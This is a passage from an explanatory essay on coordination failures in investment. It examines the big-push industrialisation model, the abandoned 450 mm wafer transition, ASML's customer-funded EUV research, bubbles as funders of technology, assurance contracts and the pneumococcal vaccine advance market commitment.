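The best-known argument about complementary investments concerns whole economies. Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, considered a region where about a quarter of the population had little or no work. If 20,000 of them went to work in a shoe factory, they would spend only some of their wages on shoes, and the factory might not find enough other customers. But if a million of them went to work in many industries that made most of the things workers buy, they would buy one another's products.

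Rosenstein-Rodan proposed planning all the new industries as if they belonged to one huge company. To show why, he borrowed an example from the economist Allyn Young. One company gave up on a new underground railway line because fares would not cover the cost. Another company first bought the land along the route, then built the line and made up the shortfall from the rise in land values. Young doubted that this rise should count as a gain to society, because land lost value in the districts that people left. Rosenstein-Rodan answered that farmland in Eastern Europe would not lose value when its surplus workers moved away.

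Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, worked out when this argument holds. For the same economy to be able to rest with all firms investing or with none, two things must be true:

profit from investing alone < 0 < profit from investing when enough others do.

One of their models meets this condition because factories pay higher wages. Suppose there are many industries, with 100 workers for each, and every product sells for 1. In a workshop, a worker makes one unit and earns 1. A factory needs 20 workers just to keep running, but each additional worker makes two units. Factories pay each worker 1.5 because people dislike the work.

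- **If one industry builds a factory,** its customers still have only 100 to spend on its product. It needs 20 + 50 = 70 workers to make 100 units, pays them 105, and loses 5.
- **If every industry builds one,** each factory has 100 workers, and 80 of them make 160 units. Wages are 150, so the factory earns 10. The wages and profits add up to 160, which is enough to buy everything.

Both outcomes are stable because a factory makes money only if more than half of the industries have one. People are better off with the factories. After subtracting 50 for the unpleasantness of the work, they have the equivalent of 110, compared with 100 without the factories.

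The economy can get stuck only if the fixed workforce is between about 17 and 25. If it is smaller, a single factory would make money, and if it is larger, factories would lose money even if every industry built one.

A big push works only if a factory can help other firms even while it loses money. It isn't enough for firms to benefit from each other's profits. Suppose factories paid the ordinary wage of 1 but needed 55 workers to keep running. A lone factory would again lose 5, but if every industry built one, each would lose 10, because a firm that loses money leaves its owners with less to spend and so shrinks the market for everyone else. When factories pay 1.5, the lone factory's owners lose 5 but its workers gain 35, so the factory still helps other firms.

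Murphy and colleagues describe two other channels. An investment can raise spending in later years, when other firms' plants will need customers. Firms can also share the large fixed cost of a railroad, for example, so each new user reduces what the others pay.

The railroad version is harder to dismiss because it applies even if a country trades freely, whereas a shoe factory that can export doesn't need local customers to be rich. The economists reply that in fast-growing countries of over 20 million people, demand at home accounted for nearly three-quarters of industrial growth from the early 1950s to the early 1970s. This shows where the factories sold their goods, but not that a lack of customers had kept anyone from building factories.

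Another objection, which they attribute to Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, is that firms needn't all decide at once. If firms invest one after another and everyone can see it, the first investment may prompt the rest. Murphy and colleagues thought this less realistic for a poor country, but it is more plausible in an industry with a few very large customers, such as chipmaking.

### The 450 mm wafer

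Chipmakers build chips on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, and then cut the chips apart. The largest standard wafer is 300 mm across. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a machine that treats a whole wafer at once can make many more chips in the same time.

George (2009), in *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers*, explains the savings forecast by ISMI, a research group backed by chipmakers. Tools would cost 1.3 times as much but produce 2.3 times as many chips. The cost per chip of equipment, maintenance, labor and most materials would therefore fall by about 45 percent. Blank wafers made up only 7 percent of the total, but their cost per chip would rise by 135 percent. The new cost, as a share of the old, would be

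0.93 × 0.55 + 0.07 × 2.35 = 0.68,

a saving of 32 percent.

In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC agreed that the whole industry needed to work toward 450 mm wafers. Their goal was a pilot production line by 2012, according to *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008). Two weeks later John Ellis, a vice president of the toolmakers' trade association SEMI, told a conference that the move had "no net benefit for the industry", as Singer reported in *SEMI*.

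Chipmakers couldn't switch to 450mm wafers without the toolmakers. A factory needs machines to print patterns, etch them, clean the wafers and inspect the results, and every one of these had to be available for the new wafer size. McLellan (2022) calls the change "all or nothing" in *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?*

The toolmakers remembered what had happened with 300 mm wafers. Intel had paid for much of the industry's move to 150 mm, and IBM for much of the move to 200 mm, but the toolmakers themselves paid to develop the 300 mm tools. By one estimate that George cites, this cost them $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm. Some had their machines ready on time, but the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, were late, so no one could equip a factory. Then the Asian financial crisis led chipmakers to postpone their orders. By the time the chipmakers were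 ready to buy, the tools were out of date and the toolmakers had to redesign them, so those that had started late saved money. According to George, the toolmakers began investing in 1993 and were only starting to see a return in 2009.

The chipmakers were cutting back in a slump, not using the toolmakers' sunk costs to force down prices, so this wasn't quite a hold-up. But the cutbacks gave toolmakers a good reason not to spend first again. Toolmakers also had little bargaining power, because a handful of chipmakers bought most of their machines.

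George describes the toolmakers' choice as a prisoner's dilemma. More productive tools would mean fewer sales, so toolmakers as a group might do best if none of them developed 450 mm machines, but any one of them could take business from its rivals by developing them. This fits companies that make the same kind of machine fairly well. Companies that make different machines face something closer to a stag hunt, because a 450 mm etching machine won't sell unless someone makes the lithography machine to go with it.

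Ellis (2010) estimated that developing the tools would cost at least $25 billion. The toolmakers' research and development budget for 2010 was about $3.1 billion, most of it already committed to other work. He also disputed the savings. Some machines scan each wafer with a beam, so they take longer on a larger one. SEMI calculated that these machines' output would rise by a factor of only 1.24, and that the overall saving would be perhaps 8 percent.

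Both sides had reasons to skew their figures. George thought ISMI's forecast was somewhat optimistic, and suspected that toolmakers were exaggerating their costs to get chipmakers to help pay. McLellan reports that cost models by the analyst Scotten Jones showed a saving of 20 to 25 percent. But in *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm*, Jones also called the toolmakers' return on investment "uncertain at best".

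Chipmakers did take on some of the work. Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries joined New York State in the Global 450 Consortium (G450C), which tested new tools and supplied toolmakers with wafers. In September 2013, the consortium reported "full industry momentum" and expected more than 25 new tools that year (G450C, 2013). (The section "Contracts and public money that get stalled projects started" covers research consortia in general.)

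By then, TSMC had decided not to push for the new wafers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), the company's former head of research describes how he talked its founder, Morris Chang, out of the project in early 2013. TSMC had promoted 300 mm wafers when its main rivals were smaller companies that could barely afford them, but now its rivals were Intel and Samsung, which were larger. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If the new wafers tied up 3,000 at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000.

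Chang sent him to consult the big toolmakers. Those that agreed to talk all opposed the change. In July 2013, the three chipmakers met in a private room in San Francisco. By Chiang's account, Intel's Bill Holt urged everyone to contribute and Samsung's representatives said nothing. Chiang announced that TSMC's priority was advanced technology, and Holt walked out.

Chiang remembers this as the end of the project, but in 2014 Semiconductor Engineering reported that Intel's executives still had 450 mm in their plans. Holt admitted, however, "We can't do it alone." The consortium closed at the end of 2016, after its members decided against an optional second phase. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) describes the ending as quiet.

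### Who or what stopped it

Weak demand is one explanation, but probably not the whole one. Semiconductor Engineering noted that chipmakers already had trouble filling their 300 mm factories in slow periods, and that no new product was in sight to fill a much larger one. Intel had so much spare capacity in 2014 that it left a new factory building empty. But TSMC changed its mind in 2013 for reasons that had little to do with demand, and McLellan knew of no work on 450 mm tools in 2022, even after a worldwide chip shortage.

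In *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, Van Gerven blames competition between the chipmakers. Chiang's account supports this, though it is one man's recollection nine years later. If he was right about the engineers, TSMC and Intel had a real conflict of interest that better communication would not have removed. Intel could have paid TSMC to take part, but that would have helped a rival keep up.

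Chiang also thought large chipmakers liked bigger wafers mainly because they squeezed out smaller companies. Toolmakers would put their newest technology only into the larger machines, which small companies couldn't afford. If he was right, some of the gain Intel expected would have come at other companies' expense, so the industry as a whole lost less when the project failed.

A single company that owned all the chipmakers and toolmakers might well have waited too, especially with factories standing half empty. Ignoring interest, a $25 billion development program that saves 30 percent pays for itself on production that would have cost $83 billion with the old wafers. If it saves only 8 percent, it needs $313 billion of such production. The single owner would also have had to take engineers away from making circuits smaller, which Ellis considered the industry's best way to cut costs. Toolmakers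 held back for so long because they feared paying first, but it is much less certain that the industry would have gained from overcoming that fear.

### How chipmakers paid for ASML's research

While the wafer project was still under way, the same three chipmakers made a deal with ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines. ASML was developing machines that could print finer patterns by using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a very short wavelength. It offered its largest customers shares in the company if they also helped to fund its research over the next five years (ASML, 2012). Intel joined in July 2012, and the other two in August.

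| Chipmaker | Research funding | Stake in ASML | Paid for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% | €2.5 billion |
| TSMC | €276 million | 5% | €838 million |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% | €503 million |

ASML (2012) planned to return all €3.85 billion from the share sale to its other shareholders rather than spend it on research, so it evidently wasn't short of cash. The arrangement mainly dealt with the risk that, once ASML had developed a machine for a few powerful customers, they would delay their orders or demand a lower price.

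The research funding moved part of that risk to the customers before ASML spent its own money. In the hold-up example, suppose the chipmaker pays 25 of the toolmaker's 40 in advance. If they later split the remaining 70 equally, the toolmaker gains 20 and the chipmaker gains 10, so both have reason to begin. Intel also committed to advance orders for the new machines.

ASML promised to sell the results to every chipmaker, including those that had paid nothing. The shares were meant to give the three backers some of what ASML earned from these free riders. The backers would also lose a little by bargaining too hard. Intel, for example, would lose 15 cents of its stake's value for every euro it took from ASML's profits. The shares carried votes only in unusual circumstances, so Intel couldn't use them to turn ASML against Intel's rivals.

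Yet the deal was also supposed to help 450 mm wafers. Intel (2012) set aside €553 million of its research funding for 450 mm lithography and only €276 million for EUV. The same backers and toolmaker succeeded with EUV but failed with 450 mm, so how they shared the cost can't explain the difference.

A better explanation is that EUV needed fewer companies to act. A chipmaker could put an EUV machine into a 300 mm factory and keep most of its other tools. But a 450 mm lithography machine was useless until other toolmakers had spent billions on their own 450 mm machines, and the deal with ASML gave those toolmakers nothing. ASML could also take control of some of the missing pieces of EUV. In May 2013 it completed its purchase of Cymer, a maker of light sources, to speed up development, according to ASML's *Statutory Annual Report 2013*.

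TSMC's objection to 450 mm wafers didn't apply to EUV in the same way, because EUV was part of the advanced technology that TSMC wanted its engineers to work on. ASML reported in its third-quarter results for 2013, just after the San Francisco meeting, that customers were putting more money and people into EUV. Intel had helped to form the first EUV consortium in 1997, but chipmakers didn't use EUV machines for large-scale production until the end of the 2010s.

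## Whether bubbles get risky technologies built

The backers in the examples so far work out their odds before they decide, and many good projects fail as a result. Some researchers argue that great technologies get built when people calculate less carefully. They say shared excitement makes people less afraid of losing money and draws in many backers at once, so projects go ahead that each backer would have turned down after working out the odds.

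In the three-firm example, a firm that pays the whole 90 loses 40 on average, while the other two firms gain 100 between them. If excitement leads one firm to pay anyway, the three together gain 60 on average. Defenders of bubbles think that the backers of railways and the internet likewise lost money while others gained more than the backers lost.

The firm would have to be very excited, though, to mistake a 50 percent chance of success for one of 90 percent or more. Excitement can more easily rescue a project that needs several backers. When three firms must each pay 30, each has to be 77 percent sure that each partner will pay, and shared excitement can make them that confident even if nobody misjudges the project (see "When backers must be confident in one another's confidence"). Excitement can also stop firms from waiting for each other. In the example of two firms that can each build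 a plant for 60, a firm that believes the design has at least an 87 percent chance of working builds at once, whatever it expects the other to do.

### What counts as a bubble

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, proposed a broad version of this idea in *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007). He defined a bubble in human affairs as excessive public or political expectations that cause "over-enthusiasm and unreasonable investment and efforts". He called bubbles a necessary evil because, without them, society would take no large risks and would stagnate.

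His mechanism is imitation. In the same paper's word-of-mouth model, each person who joins brings in *n* others on average. If *n* is below 1, the original group grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *n*). A hundred enthusiasts become two hundred if *n* is 0.5, and a thousand if it is 0.9. If *n* is above 1, the excitement can spread through the whole network.

The economist Carlota Perez used "bubble" more narrowly in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), for the financial frenzy that accompanies a new kind of technology. Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, credit her with showing that such frenzies built, and overbuilt, the major infrastructure of each era. According to Quinn and Turner in *The Bubble Triangle*, William Janeway, a venture capitalist during the dot-com boom of the 1990s, similarly argues that several valuable technologies would not have been developed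 without a bubble. A passage quoted by DeLong (2025) calls such episodes "productive bubbles" and notes that "no one tore up the railroad tracks" when the companies that built the infrastructure went bust.

Hobart and Huber (2024), in *Boom*, apply the idea to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, Moore's law and Bitcoin. In an interview with City Journal (2024), Hobart said that government megaprojects and financial bubbles both concentrate money and talent in a short period. This lets people try several approaches at the same time. The Manhattan Project, for example, tried several ways of making material for a bomb, and some failed. If three independent approaches each have a 50 percent chance of working, trying all three gives an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works.

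A boom can also bring complementary investments together. Hobart's example is electricity in American homes. As more homes got electricity, the market for appliances grew, and more appliances gave people a reason to electrify their homes.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* calls Hobart and Huber's claim "somewhat true", partly because they redefine "bubble" in ways that help make it true. The criticism is fair, because any huge project needs unusual commitment. If that is enough to make a bubble, nearly every completed huge project will have had one.

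Other definitions are easier to test. Quinn and Turner call any steep rise and fall in an asset's price a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, also look for an influx of inexperienced investors and a popular story about how the technology will make money. The Apollo program had no share price, so it can't be a bubble by either definition.

### The Apollo program

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Gisler and Sornette collected the Apollo program's budgets, shown here in the dollars of the time.

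| Fiscal year | Apollo budget ($ million) | Share of NASA's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 | 10% |
| 1963 | 617 | 17% |
| 1964 | 2,273 | 57% |
| 1966 | 2,967 | 66% |
| 1969 | 2,025 | 63% |
| 1972 | 601 | 24% |

At its peak, the Apollo program employed 400,000 people and bought from some 20,000 companies. In 1964 polls, 64 to 69 percent of Americans favored a moon landing. By the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget, and that share rose to 40 percent over the next three and a half years. Gisler and Sornette also describe people who risked their health or lives. John Stapp, who rode a rocket sled to test how much force the human body could stand, broke several bones and permanently damaged his eyesight.

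They conclude that Apollo was a bubble, because its cost was out of proportion to its returns and the enthusiasm faded soon after the first landing. But they don't put a value on the returns, and Congress was paying partly for prestige. If beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was worth $25 billion to the United States, the spending was not excessive.

This political motive explains a lot. Kennedy had hesitated over the cost until April 1961, when a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person to orbit the Earth and a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed. He asked for the Moon landing the next month. Gisler and Sornette reply that the Cold War outlasted Apollo, and that Kennedy twice suggested going to the Moon jointly with the Soviet Union. But the race to the Moon could end before the Cold War did, because one side got there first.

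Funding also doesn't follow public enthusiasm very closely. Apollo's budget more than tripled for fiscal 1964, which began in July 1963, the same month the New York Times ran a headline declaring the lunar program to be in crisis.

Apollo also didn't need to attract many backers at once. The government paid for it, and the companies were mostly selling to NASA, not risking their own money. The closest thing to a coordination problem was getting each year's Congress to keep funding the program. Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination, later wrote that no Congress had bound the ones after it, so the program had to win its money again every year. Enthusiasm probably helped here, as did Johnson's appeals to Kennedy's memory. The Superconducting Super Collider also depended on yearly votes but had no such support.

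People who are less afraid of losing money may also become less careful about doing harm. A fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967. Senate hearings then raised questions about many defects in the spacecraft, and critics accused NASA of moving too fast.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is a better test because private investors did risk their own money. It aimed to read the sequence of about three billion chemical units in human DNA, at an estimated cost of $3 billion. *Exuberant innovation* (Gisler, Sornette and Woodard, 2010) traced who paid for the work.

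In 1987, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert tried to start a company that would sequence the human genome for about $300 million and sell the data. He couldn't raise the money. The stock market crashed that October, and investors didn't want to compete with a government project that might give the same data away. The public project officially began in 1990. Two years later its American budget was $165 million, less than the $219 million its planners had called for.

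Private money arrived in 1992, when an investment company put up $70 million for the biologist Craig Venter, whose plan closely resembled Gilbert's. By 1993, private funding for genome research in the United States roughly matched funding from government and nonprofits. In 1998, Venter's new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the whole genome in three years for $300 million. The public project responded by moving its deadline up two years, to 2003, and promising a rough draft sooner. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

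Gisler and colleagues see this as a social bubble in which excitement and rivalry reinforced each other. They suggest that governments could use such bubbles to draw private money into long-term research, though they think the officials in this case were just lucky.

Their best evidence that mood mattered is that investors rejected Gilbert's plan and funded a similar one from Venter five years later. But the science had also improved by then. Researchers had learned to combine different kinds of genetic maps and to compare sequences by computer, and the government had already paid for several years of work. Private investors may have come in because others had gone first and reduced the risk. The public and private projects then raced to preempt each other.

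The stock market boom came too late to have started the project. An index of biotechnology shares nearly quadrupled between 1998 and March 2000, but until the end of November 1999 it had moved roughly in step with technology shares. By January 2000, Venter was reporting sequence data that covered 90 percent of the genome. The boom may have helped Celera raise money, but by then the public project was almost ten years old.

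Gisler and colleagues considered the objection that the backers' expectations were reasonable. They answered that the hoped-for cures had not appeared by 2010 and that experts expected them to take decades. This shows that many people were wrong about the timing, but not that a sober investor would have refused to pay. The project also led to much cheaper sequencing, and by 2010 one company was promising a complete human sequence for $5,000.

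### What a sober investor would have paid

It is hard to show that people invested too much in a new technology, because no one knows what it was reasonable to expect. Suppose a share has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. It is worth $100 on average, although about 99 out of 100 such shares will end up worthless. Some economists defend even dot-com boom prices this way. If they are right, investors did not have to be overly optimistic to fund the internet.

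Goldfarb and Kirsch object that this doesn't explain why bubbles are more likely when there are many inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent by 2000.

Even with good records, it can be hard to tell a bubble from a sensible change of mind. In 1879, investors would pay only $50 for telephone shares that National Bell had priced at $100. Within months, after Bell settled a dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, the last of these shares sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say whether this was a bubble or a reasonable response to the removal of a powerful competitor.

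Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, doubts that anyone could do a cost-benefit calculation for a truly new technology. It would require knowing the prices, sales and costs in every possible future, and the odds of each. Investors instead copy people who seem to know what they are doing. If he is right, investors can't be accused of ignoring the calculation, because they couldn't have done it. It would also be very hard to test the claim that bubbles fund projects that would fail such a calculation.

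### Technologies with and without bubbles

Sornette illustrated his hypothesis with British railways in the 1840s, the Apollo program, the Human Genome Project, Dolly the cloned sheep and the internet. He chose these examples because they fit, so they don't show how often important technologies develop without a bubble, or how often a bubble leaves nothing useful behind. Hobart concedes that luck played a part in his own cases, and says people would remember a "Manhattan boondoggle" if the atomic bomb had not worked.

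Goldfarb and Kirsch compared technologies more systematically. They studied how 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 reached the market and which had bubbles, then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies. Airplanes, transistors and broadcast radio had bubbles, while lasers, freon and FM radio did not, according to a summary quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*. Goldfarb and Kirsch also found no speculation in insulin, although it dramatically improved the health of children with diabetes.

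They found that bubbles were more likely when:

- nobody knew how companies would make money from the technology,
- investors could buy shares in companies that did little else,
- a simple story about its future was going around, and
- many inexperienced people were investing.

None of these conditions has much to do with whether a project needed a bubble in order to go ahead.

The comparison refutes the strong claim that major technologies need bubbles. It is weaker evidence against the claim that bubbles help with very expensive technologies, since a drug may need far less money than a railway network. The sample also includes only innovations that became important, so it leaves out technologies that a bubble funded but that failed, and technologies that nobody built because there was no bubble.

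*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* offers the defenders some support. This study of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 found bubbles in the share prices of 73 percent of the companies behind them. The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and raised more money when it was larger. So bubbles seem to bring in funds, but the most radical innovations also had the largest bubbles and might have attracted more money without them.

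Early electric street lighting is the closest thing to an experiment, because investors in Cleveland and London backed the same system, invented by Charles Brush. In Cleveland, Brush raised money from wealthy local businesspeople who mostly kept their shares. There was no bubble, and the Brush company succeeded. In London, small investors could easily buy shares and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies raised £7 million in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the leading Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

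The crash turned opinion against the industry, and Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. Much of London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris had electric light. The gas companies might have got the law passed without a crash, and Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against relying on one example. Still, in this case London had a bubble and fell behind a city that got the technology working without one.

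Looking only at famous crashes can make booms seem more dangerous than they are. According to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*, William Goetzmann studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014 and found that, of the markets that at least doubled within three years, only about 10 percent later gave back those gains in a crash. Whole markets are less volatile than the shares of one new industry, but his finding suggests that a period of generous funding doesn't have to end in a crash.

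### Whether the gains cover the losses

During a mania, investors fund bad projects along with good ones. In the three-firm example, a project with a 50 percent chance of success gains 60 on average, and one with a 25 percent chance loses 15. If investors fund every project of both kinds, the mania does more good than harm only when there are fewer than four bad projects for each good one.

Morck argues that bubbles usually do more good than harm because research also benefits people who didn't fund it, which can make it worth doing even when its investors are disappointed. He also cites evidence that research spending rises more than other investment during bubbles, partly because young companies that can't borrow are able to sell shares. The inventions from the booms of the 1920s and 1990s were unusually important.

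From this he suggests that countries whose institutions permit manias may grow faster than those whose institutions don't, and he quotes Alan Greenspan's remark that there "were no bubbles in the Soviet Union". This part of the argument is speculative, because the Soviet Union also had almost no private companies, and countries with early stock markets differed from others in many ways.

The losses from a bubble are easy to exaggerate. Technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange lost $4.4 trillion after March 2000, but much of that had existed only on paper. Society's losses were the labor and materials that went into useless projects, plus whatever damage the crash did to the rest of the economy.

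That damage is greatest when people have borrowed heavily to invest, because their losses can bring down banks. Quinn and Turner cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost 15 to 25 percent of a year's national output. Suppose a bubble leads a country to spend an extra 1 percent of its annual output on research, and the research returns 50 percent a year to society. The country then gains half a percent of its output each year, which covers the cost of the research in two years. If the bubble ends in a banking crisis that costs 15 percent of a year's output, it would take another 30 years of these gains to make up the loss.

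A technology bubble that investors pay for with their own savings is therefore much more likely to be worthwhile than one that runs on bank loans. (The section "Whether these problems have slowed AI development" covers the boom in AI investment.)

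## Contracts and public money that get stalled projects started

Most remedies for stalled projects remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. For example, a refund protected the utilities behind the NuScale reactor against the risk that too few partners would join, but not against cost overruns, and the project still collapsed.

### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

An *assurance contract* is a pledge to pay that binds only if enough others pledge too. In the version of the three-firm project where each firm has to pay 30 and none can cover for another, a firm needs to be 77 percent sure that each partner will pay, because it loses its 30 if either drops out. If the firms sign pledges that bind only once all three have signed, a firm that pledges gains 20 if the others do too and loses nothing if they don't, so it no longer has to trust them.

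Pledging is then safe, but a firm that expects a partner to refuse still has no reason to pledge, and even a small cost can deter it. If a lawyer charges each firm 1 to review the contract, a firm should sign only if it is at least 22 percent sure that each partner will sign. With ten firms facing the same costs and gains, it should be at least 72 percent sure.

A refund helps much less when the project doesn't need everyone to pay. Suppose two payments of 45 are enough to fund it, and everyone who pledged has to pay if it goes ahead.

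| Other firms that pledge | Average gain from pledging | Average gain from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 50 |

With the refund, a firm no longer risks losing 45 on a failed drive, but it still gives up 45 if it pledges when the other two would have paid anyway. It should therefore pledge only if it thinks exactly one other pledge is at least nine times as likely as two. If all three firms follow the same rule, each will pledge at most 18 percent of the time, and the project will go ahead at most about 9 percent of the time. They would do better to agree on which two will pay.

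Refunds do seem to work on real donors. List, in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, reports an experiment on 3,000 households that a university asked for money. Households gave more when the university promised refunds if it missed its goal. They also gave nearly six times as much when it said it already had 67 percent of the money instead of 10 percent. (The section "Why slowing AI development is itself a coordination problem" covers conditional commitments among AI developers.)

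### Paying people when the drive fails

Tabarrok (1998) proposed a stronger version in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. An entrepreneur organizes the project and promises that if the drive fails, everyone who pledged will get a bonus. Suppose the bonus is 5 and the project needs all three firms. A firm that pledges gains 20 if both others pledge and 5 if either doesn't, while a firm that holds back gets nothing either way. Pledging is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is better whatever the others do. All three firms therefore pledge, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus.

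The finished project is worth 50 to each firm, so the entrepreneur could ask each for 49 instead of 30 and keep the difference. Tabarrok expected competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down toward the cost.

When only two of the three firms need to pay, the bonus means they can't all hold back forever, because a firm that pledged alone would collect it. But each firm still prefers that the other two pay. If all three follow the same rule, a bonus of 5 raises the chance that the project goes ahead from 9 to 24 percent, and a bonus of 20 raises it to 41 percent.

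*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars to a project that was worth between 20 and 100 to each member. Members could watch the total rise, and they got their money back if it fell short of 300.

| Bonus if the drive failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed drives |
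|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Even with the bonus for early pledges, the students failed to fund about a third of the projects, all of which were worth more to the group than they cost. The difference in results between this bonus and the one for all pledges may be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less. When all pledges earned a bonus, many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some drives then fell just short of their targets.

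A later experiment by the same economists resembles the case where two of three firms are enough. A buyer needed several owners to sell, and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a blog post by Tabarrok, by the second half of the sessions the bonus had increased sales by 35 percent and nearly doubled the rate at which enough owners sold. These results are encouraging, but they come from the contract's inventor and his coauthors, and the stakes were small.

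Someone also has to risk the bonus money. But *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that offering a bonus can show backers that a project is good, because an organizer with a strong project is less likely to have to pay it.

A dominant assurance contract raises little money from a large crowd whose members value the project differently. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* considers a case where each person's value for the project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and the organizer can't tell who values it most. With 100 people, the project is worth about $50 in total, but the organizer can expect to collect only about $2. With 10,000 people, it is worth about $5,000, and the organizer can expect about $20. The amount collected grows with the square root of the number of people, whereas Tabarrok had thought it grew in proportion to the number.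 People pay for the chance that their own pledge will decide the outcome, and that chance shrinks as the crowd grows.

The difficulty disappears if the organizer knows that everyone values the project at a certain amount or more. The organizer is more likely to know this about three firms that have studied the same plans than about 10,000 strangers.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Assurance contracts can't collect money from people who don't yet know they will benefit, such as future customers and imitators. A government or charity can pay in their place, either in advance or when the project succeeds.

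In the three-firm example, a firm that pays the whole 90 alone loses 40 on average. A sponsor could give it a grant of 40, or promise it a prize of 80 if the project works. Either would cost the sponsor 40 on average and let the firm break even. But suppose the firm could raise the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent by spending another 15, which would be worth 30 to the three firms together. The firm would gain only 10 from the improvement if it had the grant, but 18 if it had been promised the prize, so it would spend the extra 15 only with the prize.

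The firm takes more financial risk with the prize because it has to raise the whole 90 itself. If the project fails, it loses all 90, compared with 50 under the grant. A small or cautious firm might therefore accept the grant and ignore the prize.

In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues recommend grants for basic research, where the sponsor can't describe the result it wants and researchers should share what they learn along the way. They prefer paying for results when the sponsor can describe the product but doesn't know who is best placed to make it.

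An *advance market commitment* is a promise, made before a product exists, to buy it at a set price if it works. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases like malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries that can't pay much. The promise also reduces the hold-up problem, in which a company may never start developing a vaccine because it expects governments to press it to sell the finished product for little more than the cost of production.

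### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the idea's first large trial, which they helped design. When it was planned, pneumococcal bacteria were killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the program started in 2009 under Gavi, an international vaccine alliance.

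Manufacturers that took part had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each could claim a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses Gavi expected to need each year. In 2010, Pfizer and GSK each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million. They received this as an extra $3.50 a dose, enough to cover about 64 million of the 300 million doses each had promised.

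This rule rewarded companies for building large factories. If the donors had paid an extra $3.50 on every dose until the money ran out, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

By 2016, the program was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. In 2020, its last year, the program bought 139 million doses, 14 percent fewer than in 2019 (Precision Vaccinations, 2021). Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives.

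How much of this would have happened anyway is disputed. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and others suited to developing countries were in late-stage trials when the donors made their commitment. A final evaluation published by Gavi found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines, but it did find that the commitment gave manufacturers the confidence to increase supply.

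The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors overpaid. According to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), 82 percent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, yet shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the pneumococcal vaccine in 23 countries. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC* reports that the Serum Institute of India later agreed to supply a vaccine for $2 a dose.

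Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. But they argue that a refusal would have done far more harm than an overpayment. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. That threshold depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

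They also compare the program with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. One other vaccine is a weak comparison, and Gavi's evaluation, which used three, noted that demand might have been high without the commitment. The program is fairly good evidence that a promise to buy can get companies to build factories, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a promise can get them to invent something.

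### Factories for vaccines that might fail

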